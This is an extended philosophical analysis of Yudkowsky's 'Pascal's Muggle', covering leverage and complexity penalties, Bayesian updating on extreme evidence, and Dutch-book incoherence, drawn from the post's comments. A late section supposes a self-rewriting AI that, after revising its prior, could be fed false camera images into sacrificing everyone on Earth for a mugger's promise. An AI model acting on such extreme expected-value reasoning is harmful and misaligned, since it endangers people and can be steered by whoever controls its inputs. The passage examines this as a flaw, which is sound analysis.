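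### Can a single observation be enough?

One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* thought that Yudkowsky had confused bits of sensory data with bits of evidence. Probability theory lets you assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to the next bit from your senses being a zero. If it is a zero, that one bit can make you believe a hypothesis that started at 1/3↑↑↑3. You could likewise decide in advance that a blue hole in the sky has a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 unless the mugger is telling the truth, and you would then believe him on seeing the hole. The reader claimed only that the theory allows these probabilities, not that they are sensible.

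This is correct, and it undermines part of the Muggle's speech. He says nobody can present him with an experience containing a googol bits, but the size of an experience doesn't limit its strength as evidence. A short message can be decisive if nothing except the truth could have produced it.

His remark about neurons still holds, and another reader developed it. It doesn't seem that unlikely that you would hallucinate a hole in the sky, or that light and sound would happen to arrive in the pattern a Matrix Lord would produce. To give the sight a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 if the mugger's claim is false, you would have to trust your eyes far more than you have reason to, only to make sure you believed the mugger when the time came.

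A third reader added that experience can't justify such confidence. Even someone who had seen only ones since birth shouldn't give a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to seeing a zero next. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance that a run will end, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a different result after n identical results. After a century of sensory data, that is about one in 3 × 10^15, so a surprising zero could provide at most about 51 bits of evidence.

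A harder case came up elsewhere in the comments. In this case, enormous computers simulate a vast number of happy people, who all see a floating label saying they are in a simulation. You see no label. If you are in such a universe, where almost everyone has one, its absence is overwhelming evidence that you are one of the few people outside the computers. This one observation cancels the whole leverage penalty. All that remains is the probability that such a universe exists, which may be very small but doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of people.

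Yudkowsky accepted that the missing label would justify the update. The reader then pointed out that, if so, almost any action would have an enormous expected payoff, because you must give some probability to universes like this one. Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded like a problem and said he hadn't considered it.

The chance of a false appearance might still block the update, because the few labelled people who fail to see their labels could outnumber everyone outside. But the description of the universe can include the stipulation that the program never fails. So premise 4 is only a claim about creatures with fallible senses, in a world where other people can have the same experiences by mistake. It is very plausible for us, but it doesn't hold in every world to which you should give some probability.

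### Accepting the equations but not the influence

In Yudkowsky's scene, a physicist with a leverage prior tries to accept the dark-energy theory while denying that her own actions matter. She suggests that the equations may be right, but that the effects of everything she does on the chance of an intergalactic civilisation cancel out, down to about the googolth decimal place. You reply that there are only seven billion people on Earth and perhaps a hundred billion in all of history so far, so her share of the influence could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. That leaves about 10^(10^100 − 13) lives depending on her, which she also cannot believe under the leverage penalty.

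One reader wanted to refuse the mugger but accept the physics. He would refuse the mugger because merely counting X people takes about log X bits of memory, so any hypothesis involving that many people should have a prior of at most 1/X. But he was happy to let the colleague's data overturn our picture of the universe, and proposed building a computer based on her theory to see if it worked.

These two answers conflict. A universe that can hold a googolplex people needs a great deal of memory to simulate, so the reader's penalty would apply to the colleague's theory too. That penalty resembles the one on memory that Yudkowsky had called a hack in 2007.

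The leverage penalty applies to a combination of three claims: the equations are true, our descendants would use them to create a googolplex people, and whether this happens depends on us. The telescope data support only the first, so an agent with a leverage prior can more consistently accept the equations and assign all the improbability to the other two. It may conclude that humanity will die out whatever anyone does, or that the people in the office are themselves simulations with no influence over the real future. The physicist in the scene therefore overstates the case when he says the equations must be wrong.

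This lets the agent learn new physics, but not that its own choices affect a vast number of people. Suppose the colleague builds a machine that runs on dark energy, and it works exactly as her theory predicts. The agent accepts the machine and the theory. It must still be all but certain that no future of a googolplex people depends on what humanity does next, and no further success with the machine can change its mind.

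Denying your own influence doesn't help much if people near you have it. Another reader asked whether bystanders who overhear the mugger's offer can believe him, since they have no influence themselves. If they can, anyone who stepped forward to help would instantly have to stop believing him.

Hanson's counting argument gives a sensible answer. If at most 100 in every N people can decide the fate of N others, and each has 50 witnesses, then at most 5,000 in every N people are witnesses. A bystander's prior is therefore up to 50 times higher than the muggee's, a difference of less than six bits, and both are negligible when N is a googolplex. The colleague's prior is also tiny, because even if her own actions cancelled out perfectly, she would still be among the tiny fraction of people born early enough to meet those who decide the future.

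### The Muggle who doubts himself

Yudkowsky also described a Muggle who doesn't need an astronomically small prior. This Muggle starts with a prior of about one in a million, which takes only 20 bits of evidence to overcome, and then explains away any evidence that might overcome it. The Muggle reasons that people who think they are important are often deluded, so he probably is too. He adds that if he finds a good argument that he isn't, he may be deluded about the argument.

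This Muggle assumes that a deluded person would have all the same experiences as a person with real influence, and just as often. Each new piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 1, or zero bits, so his probability of having real influence stays at one in a million however much evidence he sees. Yudkowsky called this an "epistemological sinkhole" and pointed out that the same reasoning would oblige the Muggle to doubt that he lives on Earth, since real inhabitants of early Earth are far rarer than one in a million. Yudkowsky also refused to believe that only people who can't tell themselves apart from crackpots can save the world.

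The Muggle's worry is partly right. A person with delusions of grandeur often misjudges the evidence for them too, so several private reasons for feeling important may come from the same fault and count for little more than one. But 20 bits is not much evidence to require. If a researcher claims a discovery that only one person in a million could make, strangers can repeat the experiment, and their results don't depend on the researcher's state of mind. If a deluded researcher's idea would pass such a test one time in a thousand, and a sound idea would nearly always pass, passing two independent tests provides about 20 bits.

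## Acting on the evidence while still disbelieving

Even a negligible chance of saving a vast number of people can be worth five dollars, so the Muggle in the alley can't justify keeping his money just by deciding that the stranger's claim has a negligible probability. Yudkowsky noticed this only shortly before publishing *Pascal's Muggle*, and it became his first response to his own objection. This response keeps both the leverage penalty and standard updating, and changes only what the Muggle does.

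### A billion lives for five dollars

Suppose that the prior odds are 1 to N, and let L be the likelihood ratio of the stranger's evidence. The posterior odds are then L to N, which means a probability of L/(N + L), or about L/N if N is much larger than L. Multiplying by the N lives at stake gives

expected lives saved = N × L/(N + L) ≈ L.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars, and you refuse. Then a portal opens in the sky. If L for the portal is 10^9, as before, the probability that the stranger is honest rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3. You tell him this is still far too small for you to believe him, but you hand over the five dollars because the expected benefit is a billion lives.

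With the same L, smaller promises work out as follows:

| Lives promised | Probability after the portal | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 99.9% | 999,000 |
| 10^9 | 50% | 500 million |
| 10^12 | 0.1% | 999 million |
| A googolplex | 1 in 10^(10^100 − 9) | 1 billion |

Once the promise is much larger than L, its size stops mattering, so an offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives is worth no more than an offer of 3↑↑↑3. You act as if your utility were bounded at a billion lives, except that better evidence would raise the bound.

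You and the Muggle have exactly the same beliefs, but he doesn't multiply his probability by the stakes. Doing so fixes the most foolish part of his behaviour, which is treating a stranger with a portal the same as one without. A stranger who wants more money then has to produce more evidence.

The chance of a false appearance, ε, still limits the offer's expected benefit to about 1/ε lives, because L can't exceed 1/ε. If the possibility of a powerful liar keeps ε at 10^−20 or above, no display can make the offer worth more than about 10^20 lives. If the portal were your only evidence, you would pay five dollars but refuse to sacrifice two billion people, even to save a googolplex.

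### Why the state of mind seems wrong

Yudkowsky called this reasoning "a bit suspicious" and thought it might be too clever. It made him nervous to imagine someone staring at the torn sky, handing over the money, and still maintaining that it had essentially no chance of doing any good.

Acting on a possibility you don't believe in isn't odd in itself. People buy fire insurance while expecting their house not to burn down. But a homeowner who smells smoke and then sees flames comes to believe there is a fire. With the stranger, even if he moves the planets, you become more and more willing to pay him but never come to believe him.

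One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* suggested that most of our reasons to approve of paying have nothing to do with this calculation. After the portal opens, you may well be dreaming, in which case you lose nothing by paying. Or the stranger may really be a Matrix Lord, and it seems prudent to give him what he appears to want, whether or not he saves anybody. If paying seems sensible for these reasons, that intuition is little evidence for Yudkowsky's reasoning.

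Another reader proposed a reason to pay that you could believe. The stranger might be unable to save 3↑↑↑3 people but still save a billion if you pay him. The prior odds of your having that much influence are 1 to 10^9, and the portal raises them to even odds. The expected benefit is then 500 million lives, half that of the promise to save 3↑↑↑3 people.

The reader admitted that this assumes people who promise more than they can do tend to deliver a weaker version. If we multiply the prior by one in a million to allow for that assumption, the probability after the portal is one in a million and the expected benefit is about a thousand lives, which is still an excellent return on five dollars. This argument makes paying less strange, but it doesn't help you discover that you really can influence 3↑↑↑3 people.

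The same reader thought larger promises deserve extra suspicion for ordinary reasons. A more powerful being is less likely to want five dollars. Also, a swindler who knows his victim multiplies probabilities by stakes will choose an enormous number.

### Bets with fixed stakes

The size of the promise cancels out of the expected value only because the stakes grow with it, so when the stakes are fixed, nothing offsets the tiny probability.

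Suppose the physicist's colleague gets tired of arguing and offers him an even-money bet of five dollars that her equations are correct. If he gives them a probability p, his expected gain from betting on them is

5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 dollars,

which is positive only if p is above one half. He started at one in a googolplex. Even if her data favour the equations by 10^1,000 to 1, p remains far below one half, so he bets against them. He would also gladly stake a million dollars against one cent. If the equations are correct, he loses.

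Multiplying the same p by a googolplex of future people gives an expected 10^1,000 lives at stake. The physicist should therefore campaign to keep humanity alive until it can use dark energy, while also being willing to bet his house that the theory behind the campaign is false.

Most scientific decisions resemble the bet more than the campaign. A physicist has to choose which experiment to run next, what to teach students and whether to trust an instrument that relies on the equations. The payoffs of these choices don't grow with the number of people who might someday exist, so he acts as if the equations were wrong.

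He can avoid this by accepting the equations and denying only that the googolplex people depend on him or his contemporaries. He then wins his colleague's bet, but he has the same trouble with any bet about his influence. In the alley, the stranger could let you inspect the program that runs his universes before and after he presses the green button, which would be as good as evidence could get. You would pay him five dollars to press it while betting everything you own that pressing it won't save a googolplex people.

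Nearly everyone who makes that second bet wins it, by Hanson's count. So whether the bet is a fault depends on whether the disbelief is reasonable. Yudkowsky's first response doesn't help answer that question, because it leaves the disbelief unchanged.

### A life for a penny

Even before the portal opens, if the stranger has produced no evidence, L is 1 and his offer is worth one life for five dollars, which is a bargain by the standards of most charities. So your first refusal in the dialogue makes sense only if you know a better use for the money or something besides leverage lowers the prior.

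Yudkowsky illustrated this with another exchange. You give the stranger's promise a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so he points out that five dollars will save one life on average. You reply that charities working against human extinction do better, but that you also like to do good on a smaller scale. You ask whether he would save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny, and he agrees. You give this smaller promise a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, so the penny also saves one life on average.

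Hanson's result is only an upper limit on the probability that a promise is true, and most strangers' promises should start far below it. Mistaking the limit for the probability itself would give a stranger who offers to save ten people for a penny a one-in-ten chance of telling the truth. It would also make every promise worth one life in expectation, so reducing the number of lives promised would not lower the offer's value.

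One reader complained that "Pascal's Muggle" seems to use 1/3↑↑↑3 as the probability after hearing the claim, when it should be the probability before. The reader is right, but hearing the claim hardly changes the odds, because a liar would say the same thing.

The penny is also a problem for Gwern's defence of a prior that falls exactly in proportion to the promise. In *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, he argued that an agent with such a prior treats one large deal the same as that deal split into pennies. But you have just refused to pay five dollars and agreed to pay a penny. Five hundred of these penny deals would match the original offer, costing five dollars and promising 3↑↑↑3 lives in total, yet you would value them at 500 lives instead of one. To be consistent, you would have to treat a series of offers from the same stranger as a single offer and apply the penalty to the total.

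### Making the sum converge

An agent that calculates expected value has to consider every number of lives that its five dollars might save, whether or not anybody has mentioned it. If saving n lives has a probability of 1/n, each possibility contributes

(1/n) × n = 1

to the expected number of lives. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the sum is infinite. The probabilities don't make sense either, since they ought to add up to no more than 1. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... passes 14 within its first million terms and keeps growing without limit.

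One reader wondered whether a leverage penalty is needed, since probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability that N people exist must therefore in general fall faster than 1/N anyway. Another reader answered that simple numbers are exceptions under a complexity prior. Nearly all numbers about as large as 3↑↑↑3 take an immensely long program to specify and so get almost no probability, but 3↑↑↑3 itself takes a short one, and a mugger can always choose a number like that.

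Yudkowsky's solution was to apply both penalties and multiply them together. With K(n) for the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies the offer, the three possible priors compare as follows:

| Penalty | Probability of saving n lives | Contribution to expected lives | Sum over all n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity only | 2^−K(n) | n × 2^−K(n) | Infinite |
| Leverage only | 1/n | 1 | Infinite |
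| Both | 2^−K(n)/n | 2^−K(n) | At most 1 |

The last sum has a limit if no valid program is the beginning of another, which lets the computer detect where each program ends. If you write a program by flipping a coin for each bit, your chance of producing a particular K-bit program is 2^−K. No series of flips can produce two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1.

The combined penalty also makes the stranger's offer much less attractive. If his story takes k bits to specify, then after he shows you his evidence the offer is worth about L × 2^−k lives. Suppose an ordinary charity can save a life for $1,000, so five dollars is worth 1/200 of a life. If L is a billion, you should pay the stranger only if his story takes no more than about 37 bits to specify.

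The description almost certainly takes more bits than that. Earlier in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky suggested that fully describing the Matrix Lord would need over 332 bits. On that figure, the offer is worth less than about 10^−91 lives even after the portal opens, which is too little to justify paying. Yudkowsky's two proposals therefore fit together badly, because the complexity penalty that makes the sum converge again leads someone to refuse to pay even while standing under the burning sky.

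The complexity penalty is easier to overcome than the leverage penalty. A few hundred bits of evidence could be enough, however many lives were at stake, and you would then pay. But seeing the portal gives you at most about 30 bits, because you might be hallucinating, so you would need a different kind of evidence that is much harder to fake.

Another reader pointed out that you might now prefer saving 10^(10^100) people to saving 10^(10^101), if the second number takes a slightly longer program to specify. Someone replied that this is no stranger than how we judge loans. You might lend ten dollars to a man who promises to repay twenty, but not to one who promises a million, because at some point the chance of repayment falls faster than the promised sum rises.

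The comparison with loans doesn't quite fit, because this preference depends on how easily a program can specify the number. An offer to save a googolplex people would be worth far more than an offer to save a specific 100-digit number of people with no pattern in its digits, because specifying that number would take around 332 bits.

### A multiverse that shares out its reality

Yudkowsky thought that a probability should correspond to something in the world, so he looked for a situation where the combined penalty would give the true frequencies. He found one in the physicist Max Tegmark's speculation that every mathematical structure exists as a real universe, an arrangement called a Level IV multiverse. Yudkowsky added that each universe has an amount of reality equal to 2^−K, where K is the length of its program, and that this reality is divided equally among the universe's causal nodes,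 the individual events that make up its history.

Suppose two universes both have 10-bit programs, but one has a thousand nodes and the other has a million. Each universe starts with about a thousandth of a unit of reality, so a node in the small one gets about a millionth of a unit and a node in the large one gets about a billionth. If one node in each universe controls all the others, the one in the large universe has a thousand times as much influence and a thousandth as much reality, so influence multiplied by reality is the same for both.

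In this picture, the expected influence stays finite because, by Hanson's count, the average agent in any finite universe is responsible for at most 100 people. Averaging over many universes can't raise that limit, as long as their shares of reality add up to 1. The complexity penalty provides suitable shares, but other rules would too. A reader made the same point about a similar scheme, in which any way of dividing a single unit among all creatures would work.

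Yudkowsky called the quantity "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he didn't understand it. He found the idea a little less strange because quantum mechanics seems to contain something similar. On the many-worlds interpretation, a universe splits into branches that share a fixed total of a quantity that determines the probabilities physicists observe. He also noted that either every universe must have finitely many nodes or there must be some other way to divide a finite amount among infinitely many.

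The first commenter on the post called the construction a patch. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky's theories of belief and decision gave absurd results together, and that he should find out which was wrong instead of adjusting one to suit the other. Yudkowsky replied that the two penalties couldn't contradict each other if a single reality could satisfy both.

A reader with a background in physics objected that nobody can test whether such a multiverse exists, so it can't justify anything. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't claiming it was real and mainly wanted to show that the combined penalty was consistent. He agreed that it still felt unnatural. That is a fair defence against the charge of contradiction, but some priors that nobody should adopt are also consistent.

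Someone else suggested that the shares might describe how much you care about different parts of the multiverse, rather than how real those parts are. You would make the same decisions, but the penalty would be part of your values and would no longer give you a reason to disbelieve the stranger.

Another commenter illustrated the division with a computer that runs every possible program at once and gives a program of K bits a 2^−K share of its time. If a program finishes after t steps, the computer starts it again. Each of the program's steps therefore gets (2^−K)/t of the computer's time, which matches the combined penalty with steps in place of causal nodes.

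The commenter also found that the rule has some awkward consequences. It gives more weight to minds that take more steps to run. It also favours universes packed with simulations of you over a mostly empty one, as ours appears to be, because it measures the proportion of steps that produce experiences like yours.

### Influence that the count misses

One reader designed an offer to get around Hanson's limit on how many people can decide the fates of others. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each simulation, he asks a few carefully chosen people for five dollars. In return, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations.

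Nearly everyone refuses the offer, and each refusal leaves a googolplex of eyes irritated by dust. Perhaps one person in a billion receives the offer, so vast influence is fairly common in this world and the leverage penalty hardly applies. The counting argument behind the penalty relies on at most ten decisions being able to settle any one person's fate. But here an enormous number of earlier people could each have spared somebody in the same simulation a speck of dust.

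Their influence is real only because so few of them use it. If they all accepted, the simulations would soon run out of dust, and each payment would on average prevent no more specks than a single simulation contains. But an agent that treats other people's refusals as fixed still has a googolplex of specks at stake, and the leverage penalty doesn't protect it.

Other readers proposed cases with vast stakes but without vast numbers of people. One asked about a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. Yudkowsky answered that a brain would need something like 3↑↑↑3 atoms, or at least as many units of computation, to feel it. If the penalty applies to causal nodes instead of people, it covers this case too.

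A harder example has only one victim. A man says he has invented an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship, and that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. Unless you give him five dollars, he will tie you up in the ship for all of that time. Yudkowsky had already answered a simpler threat of an enormous number of years of pain. He pointed out that every moment of a life needs causal nodes, so the penalty should apply to moments of one life just as it does to separate people. One reader extended this reasoning to the ship, arguing that if the man is telling the truth, you would be very unlikely to find yourself at the beginning of such a long life.

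Another reader doubted that moments of a single life work this way, because later moments include memories of earlier ones. If you remember no voyage, you can tell that it hasn't started. Like the missing label in the simulated worlds, this observation could cancel the whole penalty, but only if the passenger never forgot the voyage. Over 3↑↑↑3 years, an ordinary mind would forget it countless times.

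## Revising the prior after astonishing evidence

Yudkowsky doubted that he would look up at a burning sky, hand over five dollars and still think the stranger was almost certainly lying. In a second dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, he instead predicted that he would call his prior a mistake and stop relying on it. Standard updating doesn't allow this, because Bayes' theorem only multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

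### "You turned into a cat"

The stranger again promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars, and Yudkowsky again refuses. When the portal opens, Yudkowsky says he will have to rethink a lot of things. If the stranger wants to explain why a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3 was wrong, he will "shut up and listen very carefully". He pays the five dollars and asks whether he can add another twenty and make some other requests.

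He pays in both dialogues, but in the first he would still bet his house that the stranger is lying, while in the second he no longer knows what to think.

One commenter explained why watching a person turn into a small cat is a good example. You can't just add "people can turn into cats" to your beliefs and leave the rest alone. At first, a very convincing dream is the better explanation. But if you collect so much evidence that the transformation becomes more probable than a fault in your senses, you also have to reconsider what you knew about physics, chemistry and biology, because that knowledge was why you thought it nearly impossible.

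Yudkowsky's own example uses smaller numbers. He gives a hypothesis odds of one to a quadrillion (10^15), and someone shows him evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion. Standard updating would leave him at odds of one to a million, so he would still confidently disbelieve the hypothesis. Yudkowsky would instead say that his original odds must have been wrong.

### Evidence that should almost never turn up

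His first reason is about calibration. An agent is well calibrated if the things it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Yudkowsky argued that you should never give a probability of 10^−100 to something specific enough to write down in advance, and then meet evidence favoring it by 10^10 to 1. If you do, he said, you should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether you misjudged the prior, rather than calmly move to 10^−90. He added that an agent with well-calibrated priors wouldn't get into this position until it was ten billion days old.

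The figure of ten billion days follows from the limit on likelihood ratios. Evidence can favour a hypothesis by 10^10 to 1 only if it would appear at most once in ten billion tries when the hypothesis is false. At one try a day, that is at most once in ten billion days, or about 27 million years.

If your prior of 10^−100 is right, you have almost certainly witnessed a one-in-ten-billion fluke. A mistake in the prior may be a better explanation. Suppose that one in a million of your very low priors comes from an error in your reasoning, and that in those cases the correct prior is one in a thousand. The chance that you made such an error and the hypothesis is true is then 10^−6 × 10^−3 = 10^−9, ten times the chance of the fluke. After seeing the evidence, you should be about 91% sure that the hypothesis is true and your prior was wrong.

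This supports Yudkowsky's advice but also creates a difficulty for him, because anyone who does this calculation before seeing the evidence has to start with a prior of about 10^−9 instead of 10^−100. The stranger uses much the same argument later in the dialogue.

A reader objected that such improbable events happen all the time in the board game Risk, in which players settle battles with dice. After about 130 rolls, any particular sequence has a probability below 10^−100, yet you rightly believe that you saw the one that came up. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had singled out that sequence before the game, and he edited the post to make this clearer. If you had written down all 130 rolls beforehand and the dice matched them, you would suspect that something was wrong with the dice.

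The stranger's claim does pass this test, because he states it before he opens the portal.

### A theorem and a lemma

Yudkowsky's second reason is that people can't work out everything that follows from their beliefs. He imagines accepting some axioms and hearing a theorem X that follows from them. He can't see that it does, so he gives X a probability of 50%. Then someone shows him a lemma Y, which seems to follow from the axioms and clearly implies X. He now gives "X and Y" a probability of 90%.

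Together, these numbers break a law of probability, because two statements can't both be true more often than one of them is. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. But if you ask him about X again, he will answer 91%, because the lemma has changed his mind about what his axioms imply.

If you can't tell at a glance whether 8,051 is prime, for example, you might give a 50% probability to the statement that it is not. Then somebody points out that 8,051 is 83 × 97. You check the multiplication, allow for a slip, and become nearly certain. Arithmetic you already accepted had fixed the answer, so no new event made 8,051 less likely to be prime. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have been certain from the start.

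One commenter thought this example needed no defense. Naturally a proof makes you more confident of a theorem, and a good argument does too, though less so, which gives the stranger little ground for calling the change inconsistent. Another commenter liked the argument that limited computing power leads to changes of mind that Bayes' theorem doesn't cover. He proposed the word "surprise" for the moment when people become willing to revise their model, to distinguish it from merely receiving new information.

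In the lemma example, the factors 83 and 97 show you exactly where your estimate of 50% went wrong. The portal suggests at most that there is an error somewhere, without revealing one in Hanson's count of how many people can decide the fates of others. Yudkowsky's offer to listen therefore makes sense, since the stranger might know what the error is. But if he explains himself and the count still looks sound, the comparison with mathematics gives you no reason to abandon the count.

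### Being right 3↑↑↑3 times in a row

Before the portal opens, the stranger asks Yudkowsky whether he really thinks the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is about 1/3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky admits he must, since he isn't paying and doesn't believe an equal chance of harm could exactly cancel the offer.

The stranger then asks how anyone with an "error-prone neural brain" can be so sure, and whether Yudkowsky could make 3↑↑↑3 statements in a row and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky says no. The stranger concludes that the probability must be higher than Yudkowsky admits, and asks for the money.

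Yudkowsky still refuses. He agrees that he would make mistakes, but says this can't raise the probability of every statement he makes, because his probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

Suppose someone draws a whole number between 1 and 10^100, and you are wrong about at least one in a billion of the things you feel sure of. If that error rate required you to give the number 17 a probability of at least 10^−9, it would require the same for every other number in the range, and your probabilities would add up to at least 10^91 instead of 1. So you must give nearly all the numbers a probability far below your general error rate.

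Yudkowsky suggested that you need to worry about being overconfident about a hypothesis only if it meets some condition. The stranger opens the portal before he can say what the condition is, but he seems to have meant seeing strong evidence.

His answer rebuts the stranger's argument as it stands, but it doesn't justify a probability as small as 1/3↑↑↑3. Under the complexity penalty, the probabilities also add up to no more than 1, yet a story that takes 400 bits to specify still gets about 10^−120. Keeping the total within 1 makes most hypotheses very improbable, but Yudkowsky still needs the leverage penalty to make this one as improbable as 1/3↑↑↑3.

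### The imaginary update

The portal in this dialogue turns out to be a daydream. The stranger then points out that Yudkowsky took him seriously in the scene they had both just imagined. No evidence could have lifted a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3 that far, he argues, so Yudkowsky's real prior must be much higher. The stranger calls this "the method of imaginary updates".

The argument needs only one law of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the stranger is telling the truth, and E the event that you see the portal. H is at least as probable as H and E together, so

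P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H given E).

If you think there is one chance in a billion of seeing the portal, and that you would then give the stranger a 1% chance of being honest,

P(H) ≥ 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−11.

You therefore give him at least one chance in a hundred billion of telling the truth before he has shown you anything. If he promises to save a trillion lives for five dollars, his offer is worth at least ten expected lives. If he promises to save a googolplex, it is worth at least 10^(10^100 − 11). The leverage penalty no longer offsets the size of his promise, and this reasoning implies that you should give him all your money.

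The stranger himself uses a far more cautious figure. He assumes the portal's likelihood ratio is at most 10^(10^26), Yudkowsky's generous limit on the evidence a person could receive in a lifetime. Yudkowsky's prior must then be at least about 10^−(10^26), and multiplying even that by 3↑↑↑3 leaves an unimaginable number of lives.

Only three responses are consistent. You can pay the stranger. You can decide that you wouldn't believe the stranger even after seeing the portal, which makes you a Muggle. Or you can claim that the chance of seeing a portal is around one in 3↑↑↑3, although hallucinations are much more common than that.

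Yudkowsky takes none of them. He says "nope", agrees that he isn't being logically coherent, and calls this acceptable. The stranger objects that lack of computing power could excuse anything. Yudkowsky answers with the theorem and the lemma, and says he will revise his prior only if he actually sees the evidence, not if he is just asked to imagine it.

He is right that imagining evidence doesn't supply it. If a stranger asks you to imagine a proof that 8,051 is prime, you have no reason to become more confident that it is. But the inequality depends only on the probability you already give to seeing the portal and on what you now plan to believe if you see it, so it doesn't assume that you have seen it.

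The theorem example also doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's position. The person who gave X a probability of 50% didn't know that it followed from the axioms, and corrected the number as soon as he found out. Yudkowsky has seen the stranger's two-line argument and keeps his prior anyway. Limited computing power explains why people have inconsistent beliefs they haven't noticed, but it is a much weaker excuse for keeping an inconsistency that somebody has just pointed out.

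Inconsistent probabilities can also cost you money. Suppose, as above, that you assign practically zero probability to the stranger being honest, one in a billion to seeing a portal, and 1% to his being honest if you see one. You then make two deals with a bookmaker that both look fair to you. She gives you a cent for your promise to pay a trillion dollars if the stranger is honest, and she sells you a five-dollar bet that pays five billion dollars if the portal opens.

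If the portal never opens, you lose at least $4.99. If it opens, you collect five billion dollars, but your promise now has an expected cost of 1% of a trillion dollars, or ten billion. You gladly pay her ten billion to cancel it, and lose about five billion overall. Either way, you would have done better to refuse both deals.

The best case for Yudkowsky's position is probably that nobody could settle such bets in practice, and a sensible person would refuse them after seeing how they fit together. You can know that some of your beliefs conflict without knowing which one to give up, and it isn't foolish to decline to bet while you think about it. But this defense makes his incoherence a temporary state of confusion, which can't be part of a solution.

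### Would an ordinary update be enough?

The reader who mentioned Risk saw no need for a special kind of update. People assign probabilities using what they know at the time, and often learn later that they were completely wrong, even about mathematics. That doesn't mean they should have assigned different probabilities at the start. He observed that even a question can be evidence. You may be more than 99% sure who the president is, but if somebody asks whether he is still breathing, you should wonder why they are asking and perhaps drop to 95%.

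Another commenter tried to derive the cat reaction from Bayes' theorem alone. Suppose you give one ordinary theory of the universe a probability of 60%, another 30%, and a strange one almost zero. The portal rules out both ordinary theories. Their probability must be redistributed among the remaining theories, so the strange one might jump to 5% without any change to your prior. On this view, the stranger's word counts for a lot after the portal because hardly any rival explanations remain.

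This is a good account of how people come to accept that magic exists. It doesn't make the stranger's number believable, though, because ruling out some theories doesn't change the ratios between the others. If your prior was 1 in 10^9 for a hallucination, 1 in 10^20 for a lying Matrix Lord, and 1 in a googolplex for an honest Matrix Lord who will save a googolplex people, then the honest one is still far less likely than the lying one after you rule out the ordinary theories. The commenter anticipated this and argued that the possible lies cancel out, since the stranger might secretly save one person or kill one, so you should pay even if he has only a 1% chance of being honest. But the leverage penalty makes the chance that he is honest far smaller than 1%.

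An exchange elsewhere in the comments shows why an ordinary update can't do what Yudkowsky wants. Someone suggested that a good prior should include some chance that it is a bad prior. The reply was that a prior can't be mistaken in this sense. If you judge a prior by its own probabilities, it is always perfectly calibrated, because by those probabilities, things rated at one in a million should happen one time in a million. To conclude that a prior is wrong, you need some other standard, and Yudkowsky didn't provide one.

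### Binding yourself in advance

Even if Yudkowsky would change his mind after seeing the portal, it isn't clear that he should want to. A commenter asked him to consider an AI that can rewrite its own program. Before anything unusual happens, the AI gives the stranger's story an infinitesimal probability and a much larger one to hallucinating or receiving false sensor data. The commenter asked why it wouldn't alter itself now to treat any future cat transformation as a hallucination.

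After seeing the portal, an AI that kept its original prior and applied a likelihood ratio of a billion would value the stranger's offer at no more than a billion lives. If it instead revises its prior and gives him a 1% chance of honesty, it will value the offer at a hundredth of a googolplex lives, and would sacrifice everyone on Earth for it. Yet according to its present beliefs, practically every portal it could ever see is fake. Anyone who learned to feed false pictures into its cameras could then make it do anything. It would be much safer to remove its ability to revise its prior in this way.

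The AI has a reason to keep this ability only if it takes seriously the possibility that its prior is wrong. But if it does so now, the inequality applies, its prior rises to something like 10^−11, and it has to pay every mugger who names a large enough number. This seems to be the most serious problem with Yudkowsky's proposal, and humans avoid it mainly because they can't rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky's reply dealt with a different part of the comment.

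The same commenter thought it unreasonable to assign a hypothesis an infinitesimal probability and then jump to a measurable one after modest evidence. He suggested that a bounded utility function would fit Yudkowsky's reactions better than a specially adjusted prior.

Suppose you value saving any number of people, however large, at no more than a million lives, and your prior that the stranger is honest is 10^−11, the figure he extracted with his imaginary update. His offer is then worth at most 10^−11 × 10^6 = 0.00001 lives. If other charities can save a life for $1,000, your five dollars is worth 0.005 lives elsewhere, so you refuse. Once the portal opens and you give him a 1% chance of honesty, the offer is worth up to 10,000 lives, and you pay. You have refused before the portal opened and paid afterwards, as Yudkowsky wanted to, using consistent probabilities and standard updating alone.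 The drawback is that you hardly care whether the stranger saves a million lives or a googolplex.

### How to carry out a super-update

If you do see the portal despite all this and decide your prior was wrong, you need a new one. Yudkowsky advises questioning the evidence, questioning the prior, and listening to the stranger, but he gives no rule for choosing a number.

What you believe depends heavily on which revised prior you choose. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10^9, a revised prior of 10^−6 makes the stranger almost certainly honest, with odds of about 1,000 to 1. A revised prior of 10^−20 leaves the odds at 1 to 10^11. But once he has promised a googolplex lives, either prior gives his offer a higher expected value than anything else you could do. Any new prior that doesn't shrink with the size of the promise brings back the original mugging, and if you apply it to everyone,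 the next stranger could mug you without opening a portal.

You could also direct all your doubt at the evidence and none at your prior. One commenter said that if the stranger opened the sky and parted the Red Sea, he would strongly suspect that he was dreaming, drugged or under the influence of a device that controls perception. Yudkowsky's advice doesn't cover how to divide your suspicion between your senses and your prior, so this commenter could follow it and remain a Muggle.

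It isn't even obvious that you should give the man five dollars. Someone compared the portal to what the novelist Iain Banks called an "Out of Context Problem", and pointed out that whether you should pay also depends on the beliefs you have just stopped trusting.

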